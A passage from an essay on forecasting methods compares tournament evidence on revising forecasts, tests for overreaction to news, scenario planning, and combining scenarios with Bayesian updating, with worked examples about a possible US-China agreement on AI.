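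Organisers learn less from how often and how far someone revises their forecasts if they already have a good record of that person's accuracy. When Atanasov and colleagues added past scores to their model, the link between revision frequency and accuracy fell by about half, and the link between step size and accuracy fell by about three quarters. These habits are most useful when no scores exist yet, as is usual for questions about the next decade.

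### What training changed

One part of the study was a true experiment. At the start of each season, the organisers randomly assigned about half the participants to an hour of training in looking for base rates among similar past events, averaging estimates from several sources, and updating on new information. The training did not include advice to update in small steps.

Trained forecasters were 8 to 10% more accurate than untrained forecasters over each season, and their revisions were 12% smaller. They also revised 15% more often, though that difference could be due to chance. Smaller revisions accounted for an estimated 29% of the benefit of training, with a plausible range from 9% to 55%. More frequent revision accounted for an estimated 17%, with a range that includes zero.

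Because training was assigned at random, we can conclude that it improved accuracy and made revisions smaller. But revision size was not assigned at random, so we can't conclude that smaller revisions caused the improvement. A lesson on base rates, for example, could improve the first forecast and so leave less to correct.

A simulation in the same study tested more directly whether people should have changed their forecasts less. The researchers replayed each person's forecasts with every change scaled to between 70% and 130% of its actual size. At 130%, the forecasts on Assad would have gone from 25% to 51% and then to about 4%. At 70%, they would have gone from 25% to 39% and then to about 14%. The researchers scored the last forecast in each altered series.

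Shrinking the changes worsened scores by up to 4%, while enlarging them by 20 to 30% improved scores by only 0.3%. About 65% of participants would have done better with larger changes and 25% with smaller ones. Even those who already took small steps would have gained slightly from larger ones. Telling these forecasters to take smaller steps would therefore have hurt most of them, although the best among them took small steps.

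### Does a forecast move too much?

The simulation suggests that people reacted slightly too little to news, but a different test on data from the same project suggests that they reacted too much.

The test relies on the rule that squared changes should add up to p(1 − p) on average, or 0.16 from a start of 20%. A forecaster who overreacts will exceed this, because moving too far on one piece of news means moving back later. In the earlier example, the opening of talks on verification should raise a 20% forecast to 43%, and their absence should lower it to 11%. A forecaster who treats either piece of news as twice as strong as it is, on the log-odds scale, would instead move to 69% or 6%. If the question then resolves, the squared changes add up to 0.24 on average, about 50% more than they should. A forecaster who treats the news as half as strong as it is gets 0.15, slightly too little.

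An analyst can apply this test without knowing what the right forecast was on any day, so it is useful in world politics, where the right forecast is never known. Augenblick and Rabin used it on forecasts by 3,408 people about 291 events. The forecasts moved 20% more than Bayes' rule allows, and typing and rounding errors would have to be implausibly large to produce that excess. Among people who made more forecasts than average, those whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year usually did so again in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71.

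Atanasov and colleagues ran the test on their own participants. The average excess movement per question was 0.006 for people who revised in small steps, which is close to the standard, and 0.074 for people who revised in large steps. The larger figure is nearly half of the 0.16 total movement that a forecast starting at 20% should accumulate. Frequent revisers had a smaller excess than infrequent ones, so people who revised more often did not overreact more.

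Excess movement can come from exaggerating the news, but also from forgetting the base rate each time a new report arrives. The test can catch people who move too much for what they learn, but it cannot show that they learned what they should have, because a forecaster can pass it without paying any attention. Someone who says 20% on the first day and never updates will see a single change when the outcome is known, of 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it does not. If the 20% was right, the squares of these changes average 0.16, exactly as the test requires.

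It also needs many questions, because even a perfect forecaster can exceed the expected movement on a single one. Suppose a politician will win an election if he gets through three weeks without a gaffe and lose otherwise, with a 50% chance of a gaffe each week. A perfect forecaster starts at 12.5% and, if no gaffe comes, moves to 25%, 50% and 100%. The squared changes add up to 0.33, three times the expected 0.11. Over many such questions, this excess balances out against the more common cases in which an early gaffe takes the forecast to zero.

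Forecasts on a single question can still move enough to suggest overreaction. One of Augenblick and Rabin's formulas implies that a Bayesian who starts at 20% has at most a 5% chance of making revisions whose squares add up to more than about 2.2. To exceed that, a forecaster would have to move between 20% and 60% fourteen times. The formula is conservative, so the true limit is probably lower, but two or three large revisions would not be enough to show overreaction. There is no corresponding minimum for movement on one question, because some rational forecasts approach the right answer in tiny steps.

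### Weak news and strong news

People may overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, argue that this happens because people usually know whether a piece of news should raise or lower their estimate but are unsure how strong it is, so they treat it as moderately strong.

Their first experiment uses decks of cards in place of the bags of poker chips that Edwards used to demonstrate conservatism. A computer picks one of two decks with equal probability. One deck has more spades and the other has more diamonds. The participant sees a single card and estimates the chance that it came from each deck. The researchers showed 500 people cards that gave evidence of widely varying strength. They could make the evidence very weak by giving the two decks nearly the same mix of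 suits.

When a card justified a belief of 67% or more, people updated too little. Between 60% and 67% they made no consistent error. Below 60% they updated too much, and they treated the very weakest cards as about twice as strong as they were. The fitted curve implies that a card justifying a move from 50% to 51% takes people to about 52%, while a card justifying 90% takes them only to about 83%. Overreaction changes to underreaction at 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

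Earlier experiments had missed the overreaction because they did not use weak enough evidence. Augenblick and colleagues cite a survey of 21 papers with comparable single draws, none of which used evidence that justified a probability below 60%. Edwards's finding therefore still holds for strong evidence, but it is a poor guide to how people respond to weak evidence, which makes up most news about an AI agreement.

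The pattern also appeared in more natural settings. In another experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning as a game went on. A basket usually matters far more in the last quarter than in the first, but the fans overreacted early in the game and underreacted late, with the change coming in the third quarter. The researchers also applied the movement test to betting on about 260,000 sporting events and to some 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In both markets, the implied probabilities moved too much when the result was far off. In the options market, the excess disappeared or reversed in the last two weeks. Market prices are an imperfect record of belief because they also reflect attitudes to risk, but they come from people with real money at stake.

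These results may explain why the two tests of the tournament forecasters disagree. The movement test covers the whole life of a question, including the early period when most news is weak. The simulation scored only each person's last forecast, by which time stronger news may have arrived. Nobody has checked this explanation on the tournament data.

If the fitted curve applied to forecasts of a US-China agreement, a forecaster starting at 20% would make only small errors on single items. The AI incident channel, with its likelihood ratio of 8/7, should raise the forecast from 20% to 22%, and the forecaster would raise it to 23%. The opening of talks on verification should raise it from 20% to 43%, and the forecaster would raise it to 39%. But small errors add up when they are in the same direction. Ten independent items as weak as the incident channel should raise the forecast from 20% to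 49%, while a forecaster who overrated each one by the same amount as it arrived would end up at 63%.

This is a danger for someone who revises after every headline. Reviewing the evidence as a whole at intervals might help, but Augenblick and colleagues also found that people shown several signals together give too little weight to how many there are. Experience reduced the errors in both directions, as the advocates of practice would expect.

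The theory assumes that people notice the news and know whether it should raise or lower their forecast. For many reports about AI, the direction is unclear. A new American limit on chip exports, for example, might make Chinese leaders more willing to bargain or convince them that bargaining is useless. When people are unsure of the direction, the theory predicts that they will mostly react too little.

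### Combining old forecasts with new ones

A platform that publishes a crowd's probability has to decide how to treat forecasts from people who have stopped revising. The average tournament participant revised only once per question, so many of the forecasts are old at any given time.

Suppose ten people forecast an agreement on AI training. Six of them said 20% six weeks ago and have not updated their forecasts since. Talks opened this week, and the other four now say 43%. The plain average is 29%, which matches nobody's forecast and depends mostly on how many people have updated.

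The simplest remedy is to discount forecasts by age. If a forecast loses half its weight every two weeks, each of the six old ones counts an eighth as much as a new one, and the average rises to 39%. The pooling formula in Martin's comparison did this more crudely, by dropping the oldest forecasts.

Discounting by age works well when news arrives steadily. But if nothing has happened for six weeks, a six-week-old forecast may be nearly as good as a new one, and ignoring it throws away a useful opinion. The ten people in the example would count as fewer than five, so one eccentric newcomer could change the result a lot. The right rate of discounting also depends on the question, since two weeks may be a long time when negotiating a ceasefire but very little when drafting a treaty.

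Another remedy is to look for the date on which opinion changed. For each possible date, a program compares how well the forecasts fit a single pattern with how well they fit different patterns before and after that date, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of a change. Kairosis, a method designed for forecasting tournaments, gives the most weight to forecasts made since the latest probable change. In a simple version of the idea, if the program calculated an 80% probability that opinion had shifted when the talks opened, it could give each older forecast a weight of 0.2, for an average of 38%. If it found no sign of a shift, it would weight all ten people's forecasts equally, regardless of age.

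Such a program detects only changes in the forecasts, so it will miss an important event if nobody comes back to revise, and it may flag a fashion among forecasters as news. It would have little data on a question that stays open for years with a few visitors a month.

### When evidence arrives in jumps

Critics can reasonably object that the evidence for frequent small revisions comes from tournament questions with clear wording and firm dates. Half of those questions closed within 81 days, so forecasters got scores while they still remembered their reasoning. That is unlikely to happen with a question about a decisive lead in AI.

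The outcomes also favoured small steps. In about 73% of the questions, timing mattered and the status quo held. Assad, for example, was still in power on the closing date. A forecaster can do well on such questions by starting with a low probability of change and lowering it slightly as the deadline approaches. Atanasov and colleagues separately analysed the remaining questions, where the status quo gave way or timing did not matter. On those questions, the link between small steps and accuracy was about a third as strong and could have been zero. That analysis covered only 165 people, so it does not show that small steps stop being a good sign when the status quo changes. But it gives little support to the researchers' view that their results would hold if more questions ended in change.

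They accept that their findings may not carry over to settings where large shifts are common, such as professional sport and drug trials. A drug trial may produce no public news for two years and then settle the matter in an afternoon. Some strategic AI outcomes could behave similarly. A forecaster who gives an agreement a 20% chance, and then sees evidence that is 100 times as likely with an agreement on the way as without one, should move to 96% at once. Someone who never moved by more than 11 points, the average step of a superforecaster, would need seven revisions to get there, and every forecast in between would be too low.

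The defence is that good forecasters never limited the size of their revisions, and made small ones because most news justified no more. The tournament covered some sudden events, including the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis. On this reading, the method is to review forecasts often and revise them as far as the evidence requires. This usually produces small revisions in a slow-moving field and a few large ones in a field that changes suddenly.

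That defence gives up the slogan's simple advice, and it doesn't settle whether judgement beats calculation. Atanasov and colleagues only compared people who used judgement, so their results don't show that a good judge would beat a good judge who also wrote down likelihood ratios. They also cite supply-chain research in which experts made statistical forecasts worse with small adjustments and better with large ones. One possible reason is that the experts made small changes to look attentive. A forecaster who knows that organisers admire frequent small revisions has the same temptation, particularly on a question that will not be scored for years.

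## The case for scenarios without probabilities

Many scenario planners think that for some questions no probability is useful, whether it comes from calculation or practised judgement. To give an outcome a probability, a forecaster needs a list of what could happen and some idea of how one development leads to another. If nobody knows either, "20%" looks like a measurement but carries little information, and people who plan around it may neglect other outcomes. These planners instead write a few contrasting scenarios and look for plans that would work tolerably well in all of them.

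The best-known example comes from the oil company Shell, where Pierre Wack led scenario work in the early 1970s. Oil demand had grown steadily for years, and forecasts that extended the trend had mostly been right. Wack argued in two 1985 *Harvard Business Review* articles that this success made forecasts dangerous, because they work while conditions stay the same and fail when a warning matters most. His team asked what the oil-exporting countries wanted. Some already earned more than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to keep raising production at a low price. The team therefore described a scenario in which the price jumped. The price roughly quadrupled in the months after October 1973. Wack believed Shell's managers reacted well because they had already thought through such a scenario.

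Wack was describing his own department's success, and a set of contrasting scenarios will often contain one that resembles what happened. But he did think some developments were predictable. He compared them to heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, after which people downstream can count on a flood within days. A planner should include these developments in every scenario and vary only what is uncertain.

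Planners in this tradition ask whether a scenario is plausible, not whether it is probable. The scenario-planning scholars Rafael Ramírez and Cynthia Selin examined this distinction in a 2014 paper. A future is plausible if informed people can see how it might come about, even if its probability is only 2%. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), from the UK Government Office for Science, uses a similar standard. Experts generally felt that each of its scenarios could happen.

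Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI strategy, argues for applying the approach to AI. It says forecasters have no base rate for how often humanity safely gets through the arrival of transformative AI, because there is no precedent. The group also cites a tournament on AI progress that Metaculus began in 2019, in which the crowd only narrowly beat chance, though an analysis of other AI questions on the site found better results. A poor record shows that AI is hard to forecast, but it doesn't show that scenarios do better, because nobody scores them.

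### From weak signals to a set of futures

The work starts with horizon scanning, in which a team reads widely, including outside its own field, to find weak signals. These are early, incomplete signs of a change that may turn out to be large. The management theorist Igor Ansoff popularised the term in the 1970s. For an AI agreement, a weak signal might be an obscure engineering paper on how to check what a data centre is computing, or a new phrase in a minister's speech. The team records the source, the date, what the signal could mean, and what else would have to happen for it to matter.

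A weak signal differs from weak evidence in that the hypothesis it bears on may not have been formulated yet. When the CIA's analysts weighed the Israeli finance minister's remark, they knew which hypotheses it concerned. Bayes' rule can only move probability among hypotheses that someone has already listed, and scanning is partly a search for those missing from the list.

The team then groups the signals into drivers, the forces that shape events, such as the cost of chips or public trust in AI. It rates each driver by how much it matters and how uncertain it is. Drivers that matter and are fairly certain go into every scenario. The team builds the scenarios from the critical uncertainties, which are the drivers that matter and could go either way.

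In the simplest version, the planners choose two critical uncertainties and combine the extremes of each. For an agreement on AI training, they might choose whether the United States and China cooperate, and whether the best AI systems still need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide:

| | Training needs huge data centres | Training needs only modest ones |
|---|---|---|
| The two governments cooperate | Limits that inspectors can check | Promises that nobody can check |
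| They compete | A race that each side can watch | A scattered, mostly hidden race |

The team then writes a story for each box of how the world got there, and chooses a few signposts. A visit by foreign inspectors to a data centre would point to the top-left box. A leading model trained on a small cluster of chips would point to the right-hand column. A good signpost appears early, is easy to check, and would be surprising in the other scenarios. The team also sets a date to review all the scenarios and assigns someone to watch the signposts.

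Adding more uncertainties soon produces too many scenarios to manage. Convergence Analysis describes a study of European competition law by Hua and Belfield in which the variables had 486 combinations. Hua and Belfield mostly examined the law's prospects one variable at a time, which can miss interactions between variables. For example, most people worried about AI would prefer it to arrive slowly, but someone who learned that making it safe was easy might prefer it sooner. Kilian and colleagues had 14 variables and over 15 million combinations. They surveyed experts and used a computer to find four clusters in the answers. Clustering makes the set of scenarios small enough to use, but the set then depends on the expert forecasts that scenario planning was supposed to avoid.

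### How two teams built their AI scenarios

The Government Office for Science quickly built its first set of scenarios in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit, and published it in April 2025. With help from over 70 experts, the office grouped 27 smaller uncertainties into five: what AI can do, who owns and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Combining two extremes for each gave 32 possible scenarios. The team eliminated those that seemed incoherent, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

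The five scenarios ranged from "AI Disappoints" to "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", in which one system may have become too general for anyone to test fully. They include no new action by the British government, so that officials can test their own proposals against them. The office left out any largely favourable future because most of its experts thought a good outcome would need government action. The set therefore can't show how likely a good outcome is, and a reader who treats it as a sample of possible futures will be too pessimistic.

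An official testing a proposal asks, for each scenario, what would help or hinder the proposal, who would lose, and what would have to change now for it to succeed. When the office used the scenarios itself, it found some measures that looked worthwhile in all of them, including wider AI skills and stronger international collaboration.

In a project that ran from August 2024 to April 2025, staff at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, listed 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI. They kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another and defined each as a yes-or-no question. Several are strategic outcomes. The answer on automated AI research is "yes" if AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times faster. The answer on a safety agreement is "yes" if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China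 and the European Union, sign a binding framework that restricts the development of models above some threshold. The other questions cover useful AI agents, guardrails against misuse, control of very capable systems, the American lead over China, the existence of a clear front-runner, powerful models that anyone can download, and an escalating race between the American and Chinese governments.

*Advanced AI* (2025), by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, develops five scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions. The team started with all 512 combinations of answers, removed those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. About 20 experts from outside the AI industry commented on the drafts. The scenarios are easiest to tell apart by how fast AI progresses and how few organisations control it. In "The Plateau", progress stalls. In "Big AI", a handful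 of American companies dominate. The others are "Diplomacy", "Arms Race" and "Take-off". Each has more than one ending. For example, the Plateau can lead to cheap, useful AI for everyone or to a wave of automated hacking.

Ruling out combinations is a judgement about probability, even without numbers. The team ruled out an arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments would not make AI a top security priority without such rapid gains. That rule removes a quarter of the 512 combinations, but governments might well start racing because they expect automation. The team also dropped the combination of powerful downloadable models and no large-scale misuse because misuse was more relevant to policy, while saying that this combination was not unlikely. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, the study's main page, says the scenarios were meant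 to be thought-provoking as well as plausible.

Britain's Government Office for Science has since replaced its set of scenarios. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, treats job losses and the use of AI as separate uncertainties, for a total of six critical uncertainties, and scores each from 1 to 5. AI progress slows in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", continues in "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", and accelerates sharply in "Take-Off".

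| Set | Critical uncertainties | Probabilities | Signposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, built in 2023 | 5, with two extremes each | None | Users can work backwards from a future to find warning signs |
| Centre for Future Generations, 2025 | 9 yes-or-no questions | Considered and rejected | Dated storylines and yearly figures can serve as signposts |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | 6, scored from 1 to 5 | Outside the scope | Users ask what they would need to monitor |

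The think tank left out probabilities because it wanted policymakers to take each future seriously and think about the decisions leading to it. The British office argues, more philosophically, that "uncertainty cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". That seems too strong, since the office rewrote all its scenarios in response to events since 2023, and new data evidently resolved some of its uncertainty.

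### Revising the set without numbers

At each review, the planners note which signposts have appeared. If one scenario's signposts keep appearing and its rivals' do not, they promote it, which usually means testing plans against it first and spending more on preparing for it. If events contradict only part of a scenario, they revise it. They drop a scenario once its central assumption has failed, and write a new one if the scanners keep finding signals that fit none of the existing scenarios.

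The Plateau shows how this might work. In its storyline, funding for huge data centres becomes harder to find by early 2026, and AI agents still lose their way in long tasks. The British office's 2026 evidence counts against both. Outside funding for AI companies rose by over 200% in 2025, and by February 2026 the best models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours roughly half the time. The storyline also has coding agents becoming routine in software teams by mid-2026, but AI agents transform coding in "Big AI" too, so this development would not favour the Plateau over that scenario.

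A planner could reasonably drop the Plateau or move its stall to a later year. Slow Burn, which a different team wrote, has progress slowing after 2028. Postponing the stall is sensible if the reasons for expecting one, such as a shortage of chips or good data, still hold. But a planner who postpones it at every review will never have to admit that the scenario was wrong. A forecaster who had put a 40% probability on a stall by the end of 2026 would receive a bad score and have to explain it.

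The British office published a comparison of its old and new scenarios. It merged "Unpredictable Advanced AI" into the Knife Edge scenario, now called Take-Off, because the two overlapped. It added Augmented Growth, in which AI is highly capable but most people keep working, to balance the risks with opportunities. It renamed "AI Wild West" to Open Frontier and changed the scenario's assumption from continued AI progress to a slowdown. In the scenario where AI displaces many workers, the office raised the score for adoption from 3 to 5, because job losses on that scale would require many more firms to use AI.

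The last of those changes corrects an inconsistency and is not a response to events since 2023. The office's published reasons combine editorial fixes with responses to new evidence, so a reader cannot tell how much its view of the world changed. The largest revision is to the scoring scale, where the lowest capability score, 1, now describes systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. The office has in effect stopped planning for a future in which AI hardly improves, without saying how unlikely it thinks that future is.

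This process can easily miss small pieces of evidence. The US-China incident channel falls far short of the think tank's definition of a safety agreement, so the answer to that yes-or-no question stays "no", whereas a Bayesian would at least raise the forecast slightly. Planners can log minor signs and look for a pattern, but they have no rule for how many signs are enough, and two teams with the same log could reach opposite conclusions. The think tank made its most visible changes in response to large events and expert criticism. It added an ending to Take-off after DeepSeek and other Chinese developers released competitive models, and it added a long stand-off to Arms Race as an alternative to war after experts questioned whether rivalry had to end in fighting.

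### Robust decision making

Robust decision making does the same with a computer. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out the approach in 2003 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and planners have since used it for problems such as water supply. The analyst models how a proposed plan would perform in hundreds or thousands of futures, and a program searches the results for the conditions under which the plan fails. The analyst then changes the plan to deal with those conditions and tests it again in the same futures.

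A common measure of failure is regret, the gap between how well a plan does in a given future and how well the best available plan would have done there. Suppose a government can spend its budget on preparing to verify an AI agreement, on defending itself in case none comes, or on some of each. These payoffs, out of 100, are invented:

| Plan | Agreement | No agreement | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
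| Verification | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Defence | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| Split | 80 | 65 | 20 |

A government that wants to limit its regret can split the budget without estimating the chance of an agreement, because splitting is always close to the best choice, even though it is never the best.

The same payoffs also show which changes in probability would affect the choice. Defence has the highest expected payoff if the chance of an agreement is below 27%, verification does if it is above 69%, and splitting does in between. The forecaster at 20% from the earlier example would choose defence, at 72 against 68 for the split. After talks on verification raise the forecast to 43%, the split is better, at 71 against 63 for defence. The government needs to know whether the chance is above or below 27%, but not whether it is 40% or 45%, because splitting is best at both.

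Testing a policy across thousands of possible futures requires a model of how the policy would perform in each. Engineers can build one for a reservoir because they know a good deal about how rainfall and demand affect supply. Nobody has a comparable model of an AI treaty, and running an invented one would mostly test the inventor's assumptions.

### Vivid stories and hidden probabilities

Critics of scenarios often start from an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. At a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982, they asked 115 professional analysts to estimate the probability of events in 1983. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then completely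 suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

The two averages cannot both be right, because every future with an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion makes the scenario more convincing by giving a reason for the suspension, but adding a detail cannot raise a scenario's probability.

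Scenario writers add many details. The Plateau ends in mass hacking only if one company's giant training run succeeds, a rival matches it and releases its model, outsiders strip out the model's safeguards without damaging it, and governments then ban the publication of such models. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 6%. The same arithmetic applies to any long single storyline, including AI 2027, a widely read account of a rapid takeoff.

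Planners reply that nobody should read a scenario as a claim that every detail will come true. It represents a family of similar futures, and the details help an official notice that, say, a small hospital could not afford the new cyber defences. That is a fair defence of writing scenarios this way, but it won't stop readers from making the mistake the analysts made in Istanbul. A planner can reduce that risk by asking readers about the event alone before they read the story.

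Another objection is that people who refuse to state probabilities use them anyway. A ministry that funds defence and neglects verification is acting as though an agreement were unlikely, or as though verification would achieve little. Convergence Analysis accepts much of this. A plan that works in every scenario would be ideal, but most plans will work in some and fail in others, so planners have to decide which scenarios are more likely.

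The British scenarios show how quickly judgements about likelihood return. In its 2026 findings, the office says that advanced AI development will probably stay in a few hands, which counts against the Open Frontier scenario, where many companies and countries compete. It also advises officials to ask whether an unexpected shock would make certain scenarios more or less likely. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set by assuming high AI capability, and tested its policies against only the three scenarios without a slowdown. It chose them for relevance, but a health policy that relies on advanced AI could fail badly in the two scenarios the department left out.

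When a decision depends only on a rough threshold, defenders can reasonably reply that a precise figure would add nothing and might start a pointless argument over decimals. In the budget example, someone who thinks an agreement has at least an even chance doesn't need to know more to rule out spending everything on defence. But the threshold is itself a probability, and a planner who won't say whether the chance of an agreement is above or below it has not explained the choice.

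Without stated probabilities, readers also have to supply their own, and many will treat five scenarios as equally likely. The think tank's figures suggest that this can be misleading. For each scenario, it estimated the best AI system's score at the end of 2025 on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. Its estimate for Take-off, the fastest of the five, was 1.21, the same as the median forecast on Metaculus. On this measure, the scenario that looked most extreme matched the crowd's central expectation.

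Planners in Wack's tradition would answer that publishing probabilities has its own drawback, because managers prepare for the scenario with the highest number and stop reading the others. Other practitioners think the benefits outweigh this drawback, and attach probabilities to their scenario maps.

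## The case for joining scanning, scenarios and Bayesian updating

A set of scenarios can cover outcomes ranging from success to collapse without helping a planner judge which to expect, while a forecast can be precise and accurate about an event that hardly matters. Some practitioners therefore use scenarios to decide which questions to ask, and near-term forecasts on those questions to judge which scenario is becoming more likely.

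Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) made the best-known case for this in *A Better Crystal Ball*, published in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. Tetlock, a psychologist, recruited the Good Judgment Project's forecasters, but he and Scoblic think good forecasters are not enough. Even the best forecasters' accuracy falls toward that of random guessing when events are three to five years away. Forecasters also need questions that pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer them without asking what they meant. "Will China threaten American interests?" fails the test, though it is roughly what a policymaker wants to know.

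Their remedy is to break each scenario into a cluster of short-term questions. They use the RAND Corporation's four futures for China in 2050, which range from "Triumphant China" to "Imploding China". For the triumphant future, they suggest asking whether China would control Itu Aba, an island that Taiwan holds in the South China Sea, at the end of 2020. They would also ask whether China's economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its global television network would have more weekly viewers in Africa than Voice of America. A higher forecast on one question would be only weak evidence for that scenario, but if forecasts across the whole cluster move the same way, the United States may want to rethink its strategy.

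American intelligence agencies have long watched for signposts. In the early 1960s they listed actions, such as large troop manoeuvres, that might come before a communist attack. But analysts with a scenario in mind tend to find evidence for it, and they are bad at telling which of the day's events will matter. Scoblic and Tetlock think question clusters reduce both problems. Precise wording leaves no room to argue over what counts as a large manoeuvre, and a varied cluster stops one striking event from determining the conclusion. Questions that could count against a scenario make it harder to see only the evidence in its favour. They value earlier warning most. If good forecasters raise the chance that China will take the island from 10% to 20%, the US Navy can respond before anything has happened.

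Scoblic and Tetlock do not explain how much each answer should change the probability of a scenario. This omission matters for their question about Chinese economic growth above 10%. China's economy grew by about 5% in 2023, but growth above 10% was unlikely even in the scenario where China becomes dominant, so its absence is hardly evidence against that scenario.

### A trial on a public forecasting site

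The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried a simplified version of the idea on Foretell, a forecasting site. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) built three scenarios for 2025 from two uncertainties: whether US-China tensions would rise, and whether the AI industry would boom. Both happen in "Tense Economic-Security Balance". In "Virtually Integrated", the industry booms while tensions ease. In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions rise while the industry declines and comes to rely on defence money. The team left out the fourth combination because the experts it consulted thought it unlikely.

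The team listed predictors for each scenario, such as rising tensions, and chose statistics to stand in for them, including trade, visas, opinion polls and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. Foretell's crowd of about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students, predicted the future values of these statistics. The team measured the gap between each prediction and a projection of the past trend. They divided this gap by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval, the range in which the value would probably fall if the trend continued, and called the result the trend departure. For example, the crowd expected trade between the two countries in 2021 to be $142 billion below the projection, and the interval was $156 billion wide, which gives a departure of 0.9. The average departure for the four statistics on rising tensions was 0.6.

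Rising tensions fit two of the three scenarios, so this result counted mainly against Virtually Integrated. Page and colleagues judged the other two to be close in likelihood. They chose not to calculate a score for each scenario, because with so few statistics another round of averaging would magnify the errors. Their figures support this choice. The largest departure by far was 5.2, for remote software jobs in the first year of the pandemic. More remote work was a predictor of Virtually Integrated, so a simple average of the predictors would have put that scenario well ahead of the two they thought most likely.

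Trend departure also differs from a likelihood because it measures how surprising a development is given the past, while Bayes' rule uses the development's probability in each scenario. A collapse in trade could have no precedent and still leave the scenarios' probabilities unchanged if it were equally probable in all of them.

### The procedure with Bayes' rule added

A small team could combine the methods as follows.

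1. Scan widely and write a few contrasting scenarios.
2. Define them so that no two can both come true, and add a catch-all scenario for every future that nobody has described.
3. Give each scenario a prior, with the priors adding up to 100%.
4. Choose signposts, each with resolution criteria and a closing date.
5. Write down how probable each signpost is in every scenario, before anyone knows whether it will appear.
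6. When a signpost appears, or its date passes without it, multiply each prior by the matching likelihood and rescale the results to add up to 100%.
7. On fixed dates, review the map itself. Rewrite or split scenarios that no longer make sense, and replace signposts that have served their purpose.

Ordinary scenarios often overlap, so the second step takes some work. A government might seize control of its AI laboratories after an accident and then negotiate a slowdown with its rival. If a map has separate scenarios for the seizure and the slowdown, it needs a rule for such cases, such as counting whichever comes first. The catch-all covers futures that the other scenarios leave out. CSET's map did not include a future in which tensions eased and the AI industry declined, so Bayesian updating on that map would have treated this outcome as impossible.

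Making the probabilities add up to 100% also corrects a fault that Tetlock found in experiments he described in a 2005 book. Experts who had worked through scenarios in detail tended to judge too many of them likely, and gave them probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

The fifth step guards against two problems seen in the CIA's work. Hindsight weakened its replay of the Cuban missile crisis, and a few analysts in its Middle East project chose ratios to get the forecast they wanted. A team that commits to its likelihoods in advance can still get them wrong, but it cannot quietly adjust them afterwards.

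### Five scenarios and one signpost

Suppose a team wants to know how US-China relations over AI will develop by the end of 2030. It describes four scenarios, adds a catch-all, and counts whichever occurs first. Its signpost is the two governments opening an official channel on AI within the next year. The channel counts as open once both governments confirm that officials have used it, so an agreement to set one up, like the one in September 2026, would not be enough. All the numbers are invented.

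| Scenario | Prior | Likelihood of the channel | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated slowdown | 10% | 0.8 | 0.080 | 21% |
| Open rivalry | 50% | 0.3 | 0.150 | 40% |
| Technical plateau | 15% | 0.3 | 0.045 | 12% |
| National control after an incident | 15% | 0.4 | 0.060 | 16% |
| Catch-all | 10% | 0.4 | 0.040 | 11% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.375 | 100% |

The channel opens, and the team divides each product by the total, 0.375. The probability of a negotiated slowdown doubles to 21%, but open rivalry is still almost twice as likely. If the year had ended without a channel, the team would have used the chances of no channel (0.2, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6) and arrived at probabilities of 3%, 56%, 17%, 14% and 10%.

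The catch-all's probability barely changes, because its likelihood of 0.4 is close to the average for the whole map. That value is reasonable for futures nobody has described, since the team has little reason to think they make a channel especially probable or improbable.

The doubling depends on the team's view that the channel would be fairly unlikely without a slowdown. If the team had given the channel a probability of 0.7 in each of the other four scenarios, the figure used earlier for an incident channel without an agreement, the probability of a slowdown would have risen only from 10% to 11%. Even a large change in belief doesn't always change a decision. In the earlier budget example, the best plan stays the same until the chance of an agreement passes 27%, so if a slowdown had the same payoffs, the government would choose the same plan at 21% as at 10%.

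The total in the table, 37.5%, is the map's forecast that the channel will open, and the team can compare it with what good forecasters think before the year is over. If the forecasters say 70%, they may know something that shows the team's priors or likelihoods are wrong, or they may have seen fresh news about the channel. If that news affects the scenarios only by making the channel more likely, the team can average the two possible posteriors for a slowdown, giving 70% of the weight to 21.3% (if the channel opens) and 30% to 3.2% (if it doesn't), which gives 16%. The forecast has then changed the probability of a scenario before the event, as Scoblic and Tetlock hoped.

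The channel is equally likely to open under open rivalry and a technical plateau, so its opening leaves rivalry 3.3 times as probable as a plateau. To separate them, the team might add a second signpost, such as a year in which no new AI model beats the previous best by a set margin on a set test. Suppose the likelihoods of such a stall, in the order of the table, are 0.4, 0.05, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3. Starting from the original priors, a stall would cut rivalry from 50% to 10% and raise the plateau from 15% to 49%. Multiplying the two updates together would be correct only if, within each scenario, neither event made the other more or less likely.

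### Measuring what a question is worth

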